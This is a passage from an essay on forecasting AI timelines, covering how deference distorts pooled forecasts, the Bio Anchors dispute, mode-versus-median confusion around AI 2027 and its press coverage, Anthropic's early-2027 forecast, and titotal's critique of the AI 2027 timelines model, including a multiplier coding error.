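Our forecaster is in a similar position. She can argue in good faith that the evidence makes AGI by 2035 more likely than not, even though her all-things-considered view is 40%. But she has to tell her readers about the 40%. Few people make major life decisions based on what they read about Newcomb's problem, but 80,000 Hours' readers may choose careers partly based on AI forecasts, and they will assume that a forecaster's number is what she believes.

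### How a blended number misleads

If three forecasters judge the chance of AGI by 2035 to be 20%, 20% and 80%, their average is 40%. But if the second privately averages her number with the third's before anyone speaks, she reports 50%, and the average of the public forecasts rises to 50%. It rises even though nobody has learned anything new about AI, because the third forecaster's judgement now has half of the total weight instead of a third.

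The problem gets worse if the first forecaster also defers to the others. He averages his 20% with the announced 50% and 80%, and announces 50% too. The public average is now 60%, and the judgement of the forecaster who said 80% gets two thirds of the weight.

A more sophisticated pooling rule wouldn't solve this, because the listeners don't know what went into each number. If the second forecaster had said "20% on my own reading, 50% after talking to a colleague", the listeners could have used the 20% in their average and still known the probability she would bet on. Barnett gives a medical example in which two equally good doctors reach opposite diagnoses and compare notes. The modest doctor then suspends judgement, while the stubborn one sticks with the original diagnosis. A patient who hears only their final opinions will side with the stubborn doctor, although the evidence is evenly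 balanced.

This can easily happen with AI timelines. In 2022 the median forecast on Metaculus for human-level AI was 2052, the same as the median in a well-known report by Ajeya Cotra. But the Metaculus forecasters could have read her report, as Alexander (2022) noted in *Biological Anchors*. A survey of 352 AI experts had given a median of 2062. Its respondents answered before she wrote the report, so their rough agreement with her is better evidence than the exact match on Metaculus.

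### Does hearing from others make groups less accurate?

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students answer each of six factual questions about geography and crime five times. When students saw other people's answers between rounds, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the groups' collective error didn't fall. An outsider who saw the narrow range of final answers would have trusted it too much.

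In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) put 1,360 people into online groups of 40. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the groups' estimates became more accurate after people saw each other's answers, because those further from the truth tended to revise more. When one person was connected to everybody, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

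Both experiments used questions with known answers, and participants shared their numbers without giving reasons. Forecasters of AI also exchange arguments, which should help. But a few prominent forecasts reach nearly all of them, so the forecasters probably resemble Becker's centralised groups more than the equal ones.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) uses a computer model to study what happens when people's opinions also determine what they investigate. Simulated scientists choose between two methods with almost the same success rate. Each scientist tests whichever method looks better so far and learns from the results of those they are connected to. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections or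 more stubborn members make this error less often, though they take longer to agree. Groups with both may disagree for too long to be useful. In later simulations, other researchers found the benefit mainly when the better method was very hard to identify.

Zollman's result complicates Aird's advice to act on the all-things-considered view, because if every researcher did that, they might all drop the same unpopular idea. One of Aird's readers argued for letting independent impressions guide research and career choices. A forecaster could reasonably use her own impression to decide what to investigate, where the group gains from variety, and her all-things-considered view to decide what to bet.

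### The Bio Anchors report

In 2020 Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that probably supplied most of the money for AI safety. It asked her to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her report became known as Bio Anchors because she used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system.

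Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 basic arithmetic operations per second. She assumed that an AI would be somewhat less efficient and need 10^16. She estimated that training it would take between 10^30 and 10^36 operations, depending on the length of the tasks it had to learn from. Her three other estimates were 10^24 for the computation a brain performs while growing up, 10^33 for an approach modelled on the genome, and 10^41 for all of animal evolution.

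At 2020 prices, 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. But Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and companies to spend more and more on training. She then calculated when somebody could afford the computation in each of her estimates and weighted the results by how plausible she found each estimate. This gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

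These were probabilities that training would be affordable. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explained that she used affordability as a proxy for arrival, and that there were reasons to expect the real date to be earlier and others to expect it to be later.

### Yudkowsky's attack and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had received money from Open Philanthropy, attacked the report in a long 2021 essay. He argued that the first AGI would use computation so differently from a brain that almost nothing about its requirements could be inferred from the brain's. He also pointed to earlier attempts, such as Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. He found it suspicious that such an elaborate calculation had produced a date 30 years away, since forecasters have long joked that strong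 AI is always 30 years away. He offered no distribution of his own, but said that if he had to name a direction, 2050 was too late.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report. He said Cotra had estimated when one particular route to AGI would become affordable, without assuming that AGI would come from the methods of 2020. If someone found a cheaper route first, AGI would come earlier, so her date was closer to a soft upper limit than a prediction. Karnofsky also quoted her statement that the model did not directly estimate the probability of transformative AI. People who accepted the analysis held quite different all-things-considered views. His own median was about 2060, while he knew several people whose medians were 15 years away or less.

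His distinction is correct, and a critic who attacks a model's output should first find out how much its author believes it. But Cotra wrote in 2022 that her all-things-considered probabilities in 2020 had been roughly the same as the model's results, because other ways of thinking about the question hadn't moved her much. So Yudkowsky was right to treat a median of about 2050 as her view. Karnofsky also admitted that he and Cotra tended to adjust towards later dates because they thought dramatic claims carried a burden of proof. A critic can dispute that adjustment separately from the model only if the forecaster has disclosed it.

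Yudkowsky's better objection was that an upper limit holds only if the route would work, which he doubted. Karnofsky thought something close to it would probably work, but accepted that there was room to disagree. He also conceded that the report gave people who had short timelines on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that the change for 2036 implied a likelihood ratio of about 3 for everything she had seen and worked out since 2020.

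Her most important reason was that she had lowered her estimate of how capable an AI would need to be. In 2020 she had imagined an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems would quickly develop the remaining abilities. If AI researchers made progress ten times as fast as human ones, they would finish a ten-year task in one year. AI research also seemed easier to learn than most science, since an AI could practise on short coding tasks and wouldn't need to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do.

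Cotra's other reasons for updating were closer to ordinary evidence. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. Her starting figure for computation per dollar had also been nearly ten times too low. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more research spending than her original trend lines allowed for.

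The ten-year change overstates how much she learned about AI between 2020 and 2022, because some of it came from correcting an error and some from switching to a less demanding milestone. A reader using her revision as evidence about the original milestone should have changed their own forecast by less than she did.

Cotra also described the social pressures on her and said she wasn't sure what to do about them. A large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to move too little. But most of the people around her expected AI soon. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, which is what most economists and AI researchers would have said. She did not estimate the size of either effect, so readers who already knew her friends' forecasts couldn't tell how much of her new median was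 independent of those forecasts.

### What Open Philanthropy believed

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in late 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He said that Open Philanthropy had believed in a median timeline of 30 years or more and a risk of AI ruin below 10%, had let these beliefs control its funding, and had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had held real power over the money before ChatGPT appeared, not just that the foundation had tolerated internal debate.

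A researcher whose centre had received money from Open Philanthropy agreed that a median of about 30 years and a risk of about 10% fairly summarised the funder's beliefs around 2020. But the researcher doubted that these numbers had much effect on technical grants, because funders prefer to act on the scenarios they can influence most, which tend to be the early ones. Another reply quoted Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that a greater than 10% chance of AGI within 20 years was important to his decision to prioritise AI risk.

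Karnofsky repeated the probabilities he had published in 2021: at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He had since raised his estimate to more than 50% by about 2031. He accepted that the old figures might count as bad timelines, but not that they had led to bad decisions, because even a 10% chance by 2036 had seemed enough to justify urgent action.

The replies are persuasive about the grants. A funder can expect AGI in 2060 and still spend most of its money preparing for 2030, so its median is a poor guide to its behaviour. Yudkowsky has a stronger case about the foundation's public influence. Outsiders saw a long, careful report with a median of about 2050, and few would have known the foundation was preparing for much earlier dates.

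Keeping a forecast private can protect other people's independent impressions, but it can also skew the average that the public hears. In the discussion, the researcher at the funded centre recalled asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the foundation didn't want the people it funded to adopt its beliefs. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation said they wanted to take short timelines seriously, but insisted on confidentiality because they feared drawing others into AI development. If the person at 80% in the earlier example keeps quiet, the public hears an average of 20%.

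### How the report fared

By 2026 Cotra's median looked too late to most people who followed the field. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who had also worked on *AI 2027*, traced most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate was about 200%. With growth in spending and hardware included, she had expected the effective computation for training to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

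GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so reaching 10^33 requires a ten-billion-fold increase. That would take 18 years if training compute grew at a constant 3.6-fold a year, and less than ten years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, and then assumed slower progress than the study found. Her warning let critics know which input to check. However, in 2022 Alexander tried several changes of his own, including faster algorithmic progress but also slower hardware gains and lower spending. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the result seem much more robust than it was.

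| Forecast | Year stated | Kind of number | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report | 2020 | Model output, close to her all-things-considered view | About 2052 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | All-things-considered view | About 2060 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Personal timelines, with a lower bar | About 2040 |
| Tom Davidson's successor model | 2023 | Model output | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with updated inputs | 2025 | Model output | 2030 |

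Alexander credits Cotra with choosing the right quantities to measure, since AI has improved largely through more computation, as she expected. He thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction of her error, although the new paradigm Yudkowsky thought might overtake deep learning has not appeared. Yudkowsky had reasoned that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded early or because something replaced it, and early success for deep learning now looks more likely.

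The dispute won't be settled until AGI arrives or fails to. In the 2025 discussion, one participant tried to score the two sides and had to infer Yudkowsky's median, about 2028 to 2030, from a half-serious bet and a tweet. On that reading, he will have done better than Cotra if AI capable of replacing humanity arrives before 2037, which the participant thought 55% likely, and worse if it arrives later. Yudkowsky answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to publish a lot of wrong claims. That is a fair defence of giving no number, but withholding one makes it hard for others to learn from the comparison how far to trust him next time.

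### Choosing the safer number afterwards

A forecaster who publishes both her own judgement and her view after deferring to others can cheat by choosing afterwards which one to be judged on. Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance on her own judgement and 40% after deferring. If AGI arrives by then, she can cite the 60%, and if it doesn't, she can cite the 40%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. By choosing afterwards, she gets 0.16 in either case, while someone who believes 40% and commits to it should expect 0.24.

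Bio Anchors was open to this suspicion because Karnofsky defended its median as a soft upper limit, but Cotra had also called the model's probabilities a rough central estimate. Transformative AI arriving in 2030 would fit the first description, and its arrival in 2055 would fit the second. Karnofsky's own forecast was harder to reinterpret, because he had published his probabilities and said which other values he would find reasonable.

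A forecaster can remove the temptation by saying in advance which number counts. It should normally be her all-things-considered view, since that is the one she would bet on. She should still score her independent impressions separately to see whether deferring helps. If they do better over a few dozen resolved questions, she is probably deferring too much or to the wrong people. In *Updating my AI timelines*, one forecaster concluded that he should perhaps have trusted his own model, which he could do only because he still had its prediction of human-level language models by 2030.

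### Where your own evidence ends

Hanson (2009), in *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*, liked the idea of separate terms for direct and indirect evidence but doubted there was a clear line between them. He asked which person has an impression and which has a belief if he has just looked something up in an encyclopedia and someone else vaguely remembers doing so long ago.

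If an impression can include only what a person has verified, as Salamon and Rayhawk proposed, hardly anyone would have an independent impression about AI, because almost everything people know about it comes from others' measurements. Aird instead lets an impression include facts and arguments learned from others, such as the encyclopedia entry. The impression leaves out only the fact that those people hold a particular view on the question.

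The line between a forecaster's own judgement and deference is sometimes unclear. Cotra's figure for the brain came from a colleague who chose his range partly because most experts gave similar numbers. She also relied on another colleague's summary of one older study of algorithmic progress. Neither input was an opinion about when AI would arrive, so both belong in her independent impression under Aird's rule. But two forecasters who trust the same experts about the brain are not fully independent, even if neither has asked the other for a date. Each should list the main inputs they took on trust, so that readers can see where the forecasts overlap.

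The influence that Cotra described in 2022 is harder to separate from her own judgement. She spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI advanced quickly and hardly any imagining slow ones, and she found herself less curious about sceptics than she thought she should be. Her friends' opinions may have shaped which arguments she examined closely, even if she never deferred to them. She couldn't have corrected for that by subtracting a few points, but she did tell readers which way the people around her leaned.

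## Changing a credence without changing the stated conclusion

A forecaster who lowers her probability of AGI by 2035 from 60% to 40% must withdraw the claim that it is "more likely than not". She may be able to keep everything else she has published on the question, because a stated conclusion summarizes a probability distribution in a few words, and those words often stay true when the distribution shifts.

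### How a sentence stands in for a distribution

Some conclusions depend on a threshold. "More likely than not" is correct at any credence above 50%, whether 51% or 95%. A phrase such as "a serious possibility" also implies a threshold, but nobody has agreed where it lies. Other conclusions report a summary, usually the median date or the modal year, and leave out how widely the probability is spread.

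Sherman Kent, who helped to run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered in 1951 how differently people read the phrase "serious possibility". His office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

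In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he tells this story, Kent proposed tying words to numbers. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "chances about even" would mean 50%, give or take 10. With a scale like this, readers don't have to guess what the words mean, but the words still don't follow the credence closely. Our forecaster could move from 60% to 40% and still say "chances about even", but if she moved from 42% to 38%, she would have to switch to "probably not".

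Saying "I believe AGI will arrive by 2035" raises the same difficulty. According to the Lockean thesis, a common philosophical account that Richard Foley named after John Locke, it is rational to believe a claim when it is rational to have a credence in it above some threshold. The threshold is higher than 50% and may depend on what is at stake. Suppose a forecaster's threshold is 90% and a critic persuades her to move from 97% to 92%. She has taken the critic seriously, since the odds she gives the claim have fallen by almost two thirds, but she still believes it.

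This account runs into trouble when claims are combined. You can be 99.9% sure that each of a thousand lottery tickets will lose, and therefore believe that each will lose, while knowing that one of them will win. Similarly, if each of the five steps in a forecaster's scenario has an 85% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the forecaster may reasonably believe in every step, but the whole sequence has only a 44% chance.

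### When the words have to change

A forecaster should change her stated conclusion when her credence crosses the threshold that it implies. She should also tell readers when her credence has moved enough to change what they ought to do, even if her stated conclusion is still accurate.

Suppose a company could spend $1 million on preparations that would save it $5 million if AGI arrives within five years. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival is above 20%. If a forecaster's estimate falls from 25% to 15%, the company should cancel its preparations, although most people would call both figures "unlikely". The company can ignore a larger revision from 60% to 40%, although it overturns "more likely than not". The forecaster can't know every reader's costs, so she should publish the number along with her conclusion in words.

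A full distribution shows how differently kinds of conclusion respond to the same criticism. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving within a year, then 16%, 13%, 10% and 8% in the next four years. She spreads 30% evenly over years 6 to 15 and leaves 15% for later or never. A critic persuades her to take 2 percentage points from each of the first five years and spread them over years 6 to 15.

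| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 8, 16, 13, 10, 8% | 6, 14, 11, 8, 6% |
| Years 6 to 15 | 3% each | 4% each |
| Later or never | 15% | 15% |
| Modal year | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| Median | Year 5 | Year 7 |
| Chance within 5 years | 55% | 45% |
| Chance within 10 years | 70% | 65% |
| Chance within 15 years | 85% | 85% |

She could keep a stated conclusion of "most likely in year 2", but she would have to withdraw "probably within five years". "Probably within 15 years" would be as well supported as before, because the critic didn't persuade her to move any probability beyond year 15.

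The mode can also change when almost nothing else does. If the critic had persuaded her to move only 2 points from year 2 to year 3, her modal year would have become year 3, but her median and her chance of arrival within five years would have stayed the same. The median is therefore a better measure of how far a forecaster has moved, although it doesn't measure the spread either.

Readers also need to compare the old mode with the new mode, and the old median with the new median. If they remember the old mode and hear the new median, they will think the date has slipped by five years, from year 2 to year 7. Comparing the old median with the new mode will make them think AGI is now expected three years sooner, although the critic argued for later arrival.

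### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues began their scenario, *AI 2027*, in early 2024, his median year for AGI was 2027. By February 2025 he had moved it to 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The scenario came out in April with its dates unchanged. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, from AXRP, Lifland explained that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. His own median was already 2031. All the authors still thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it, so the year in the title, originally Kokotajlo's median, was now closer to the group's mode.

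The authors disclosed this in a footnote, but many readers missed it. Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on the date more than the group expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the authors' median. The introduction probably added to the misunderstanding by calling the scenario "our best guess about what that might look like", since most people would take a best guess about a date to be the middle of the range.

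Writing a story around a likely year is reasonable, since the story has to happen at some time and any particular year will be improbable. But a writer can't produce a realistic scenario by choosing the most likely outcome at every point. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A scenario that always followed the most likely outcome would never include such an event, even though the chance of at least one in two years is 52%. He also said that some details had to be specific and were therefore unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story.

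These are good reasons for the scenario's dates, but they don't excuse leaving the medians in a footnote. Many people see a title but never read the story, and a subtitle giving Kokotajlo's median of 2028 would have told them most of what they needed to know. One advantage of the definite date was that it committed the authors to a schedule. They could later calculate that progress at 65% of the predicted pace would put the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for other changes in the rate of progress.

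### The "delay" of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that it predicted a later date for AI catastrophe. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began by saying that a leading expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

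The AI Futures Project replied that these and similar reports had compared its old modal year with the output of its new model. Comparing old and new figures of the same kind gives smaller changes.

| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2–3 years |
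| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3–4 years |
| Superintelligence, scenario against new model | Late 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |

The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, and The Independent's overall figure of three years was close to the change in the medians. But anyone who compared The Independent's date of 2034 with the 2027 in the title would have thought the forecasters had more than doubled their estimate of the time remaining.

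The 2034 date came from the default display on the model's website, which used Lifland's assumptions, but the articles presented it as Kokotajlo's view. The display also showed what the model produced when every input was set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of all the model's simulations. Suppose two stages of progress each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. Each has a median of one year, so running the model on medians gives a total of two years. But both stages are quick only 36% of the time, and the median total is 11 years. Lifland described a milder case to AXRP. His medians for an Automated Coder and for TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

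The group also complained that The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied that it was confident about 2027, but this complaint is less clear-cut. The Guardian's story seems to have included the necessary caveat, because a retelling of it by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that other team members expected later dates. The Independent also called 2027 the most likely year, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published. Only readers who already knew how a mode differs from a median could have worked out from either account that the comparison was wrong.

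The forecasters accepted part of the blame. They called the comparison wrong "but tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They had heard from other people, besides the journalists, who couldn't tell how their views had changed. They published a table that separated modes, medians and model outputs, and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's assumptions. They had labelled the old default as Lifland's, but the label beside the graph evidently wasn't enough, because the public associated the whole project with Kokotajlo.

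One reader suggested that they use consistent probability words like those Kent had proposed. That might have helped with the complaint about confidence, but it would have done little to clarify the dates. "2027" and "2034" were already precise, and readers needed to know what each one measured.

The group maintained that its main conclusions had survived the revision: AGI might come soon, people should prepare for that, and nobody could confidently name the year. In support, Lifland said on AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. For someone deciding whether to prepare at all, that probability is a better response to the headlines than the corrected medians.

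Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier again in April, and by November 2026 the group had announced that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The headline sounds more certain than the forecasts beneath it, where a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was no more than likely. In response, thezvi worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility.

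Their credences may have been close. If the authors gave the superhuman researcher 60% and thezvi gave it 45%, they would be on opposite sides of "more likely than not", but their odds would differ by a factor of less than two. They would also give readers much the same advice. thezvi thought a plan was bad if it required more time than 2027 allows or if it would fail if the crucial events came later.

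### Anthropic's early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House science office recommendations that included a forecast of "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research compared the company's statements and found that they implied quite different credences. In a blog post about the recommendations, Anthropic said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The recommendations said the systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. The blog post attributed its forecast to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

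"Expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" is compatible with 25% or less. Anthropic's recommendations also said that powerful AI *will* be built during the current administration, which Redwood Research took to imply perhaps 80% by January 2029. For the sake of argument, Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant about 50% by early 2027, and put its own estimate at 6%.

How much anyone can learn from the result depends on the credence Anthropic left out. Redwood Research gave a 94% chance that powerful AI wouldn't arrive in time. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio in favour of Redwood Research's view would be about 1.25 if Anthropic meant a 25% chance of arrival, 1.9 if it meant 50%, and 3.8 if it meant 75%. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the ratio in Anthropic's favour could be anywhere from 4 to more than 12. Without a stated credence, Anthropic could later describe a miss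 as an unlucky forecast or as a possibility that didn't happen, and both descriptions would fit something it had written.

Redwood Research tried to prevent this by specifying that the prediction would be clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. It also sketched the progress needed along the way. By September 2026, for example, AI would have to be making Anthropic's research engineers about five times as productive.

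Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like the early-2027 forecast was still the company's view. By November 2026 the forecast looked less far-fetched than it had a year earlier. Redwood Research had guessed that AI progress would speed up by about 70% if engineers became ten times as productive, which matches the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimate. Anthropic may therefore even have been ahead of the schedule Redwood had sketched, although both figures are very uncertain. Redwood had said in advance that it would raise its credence from 6% to about 15% if the first half of 2026 matched its sketch.

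Anthropic's own data still suggested a later date. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the company's published graph of how much of its research and development was automated, and got a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Redwood Research had judged powerful AI to be a more demanding milestone than that. The extrapolation doesn't allow for AI accelerating its own development, so its date could easily be several months too late. Even so, as of November 2026, powerful AI probably still had a less than even chance of arriving by early 2027, which would contradict a forecast worded "we expect" but not one worded "could".

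### Conclusions that survive anything

A forecaster whose stated conclusion is vague may be able to keep it however far her credence falls. Suppose she calls AGI by 2035 "a serious possibility" at 60%, then encounters a series of independent findings, each half as probable if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Her credence drops to 43%, then 27%, 16% and 9%. She has updated correctly each time, but she can still call the possibility serious at every step, so her public position has become impossible to refute. A sceptic who says that AGI "isn't imminent" can likewise keep saying so as his credence rises.

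Phrases such as "soon" and "within five years" make this worse, because the period they refer to moves forward with the calendar. After listening to her critic, the forecaster in the worked example gave AGI a 45% chance of arriving within five years. The remaining 55% included 20 points for the following five years. If the first five years pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, her new five-year forecast is 20/55, or 36%. She could honestly call AGI within five years a serious possibility on both occasions, and a listener might reasonably wonder what would make her stop saying so.

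She can prevent this by naming the threshold and a calendar date in her first publication. She might write, "I'll call AGI by the end of 2035 a serious possibility for as long as I give it at least 20%." She would then have to withdraw the phrase after the third finding. If *AI 2027* had stated in April 2025 how low its probability for 2027 would have to fall before that year no longer counted as plausible, journalists could have checked whether the January revision put the probability below that threshold.

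Any such line is somewhat arbitrary, and it gives a forecaster whose credence is 21% a reason to resist the next small piece of evidence that would lower it. She can reduce the temptation by always publishing her credence beside the phrase, since readers will then see that 21% and 19% are nearly the same forecast. Readers would know she was claiming very little if she instead set the threshold at 1% so that she never had to withdraw a conclusion.

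## Answering a detailed critique: the AI 2027 timelines model

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, it also released the calculations and code behind the scenario's dates. In June, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique almost as long as the original write-up. The project replied briefly soon afterwards and at length in December. Both sides shared their code, and the project eventually calculated how far the corrections moved the forecast, which rarely happens in arguments about AI timelines.

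### How the model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. It uses two methods, and the simpler one drew most of the criticism. That method extends METR's trend in time horizons, starting from the 15-minute tasks that the best public model of early 2025 completed 80% of the time. The forecasters assumed that the time horizon was doubling about every four and a half months. Jurkovic set the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need at a month and a half of human work, and Lifland set it at ten years.

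They also had to decide whether the doublings would continue at the same rate. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the rate would stay steady, 45% that it would speed up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% that it would slow down. The table shows how much this choice matters, counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

| Time horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady rate | Each doubling 10% shorter |
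|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 working years | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |

On the accelerating curve, raising the requirement from six weeks of work to a thousand years adds only one year to the forecast. The later doublings take so little time that the curve reaches infinity after 45 months.

The forecasters then added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and shortened the whole path to allow for AI speeding up AI research. They ran the calculation many times, drawing most inputs from ranges. Lifland's inputs gave a median of August 2027.

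The second method started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases. With Lifland's inputs, its median was December 2028, though his all-things-considered median was 2030.

### What titotal objected to

titotal's main target was the accelerating curve. The authors hadn't explained why each doubling should take 10% less time, and they had treated that figure as certain, although the result depends heavily on it. The curve also reaches infinity on nearly the same schedule wherever it starts. A Reddit user who changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a median of 2035.

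One of the authors' arguments for acceleration counted against it. They had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal replied that shrinking delays bring release dates closer together, which makes progress look faster than it is.

titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past, a test known as backcasting. It implied that AI research was moving 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same write-up, was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The accelerating curve also fitted METR's earlier measurements badly.

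The authors had meanwhile publicised a graph of time horizons curving steeply upwards, which Scott Alexander presented as *AI 2027*'s prediction. titotal could not find this curve in the model's code. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. By then, Alexander and Kokotajlo had pointed to new AI results near the curve as modest support for the forecast.

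Finally, titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, without endorsing any. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from within a year to never. METR's own steady trend reached Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on the model, but offered no forecast to replace it.

### The first reply

Lifland answered in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the graph didn't represent a typical run of the model, and he dropped the argument about release delays. He also accepted that the RE-Bench step perhaps didn't belong in the second method. The group had advertised a bounty for finding mistakes, and awarded titotal $500.

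Lifland also apologised for changing the model on the website without announcing it. The new version's median dates for superhuman coders were 2029 and 2030, two years later than before, though it still gave roughly a 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explained that the group had started its blog partly to announce when its members changed their minds. Readers could reasonably have expected to learn about a two-year change there rather than from a reply to a critic.

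He then claimed that the critique wasn't strong enough to overturn the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, or to move the authors' overall median significantly. He later edited the comment to say that a significant move in the median was plausible.

The second claim was premature, because Lifland hadn't yet checked the part of the model that mattered most. Later in the same comment, he wrote that they hadn't had a chance to look closely at titotal's section on how AI speeds up AI research, but that the size of the effect seemed reasonable intuitively. The most consequential mistake titotal had exposed turned out to be in that part of the model. Saying "We don't know yet how far this will move our median" would have been accurate and would have done the authors little harm.

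### What the corrections did to the forecast

The AI Futures Project published its full answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December. The project had found a coding mistake that explained much of the poor backcast.

The model represents AI's help with research as a multiplier, where 1 means no help. The multiplier starts at about 1.1, meaning that research goes 10% faster than it would without AI, and reaches about 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland had meant the extra speed to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway along, it should be the geometric mean of the two:

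intended multiplier = 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code applied the same rule to the whole multiplier, including the 1:

actual multiplier = √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Halfway to the superhuman coder, the simulated research was therefore moving more than 60% too fast. The faulty formula's multiplier also drops below 1 when run back into the past, which would mean that AI tools once slowed researchers down, while the intended formula always stays above 1. The backcast was a useful test because anyone could see that the multiplier for 2022 was wrong, even though nobody could check the one for 2027.

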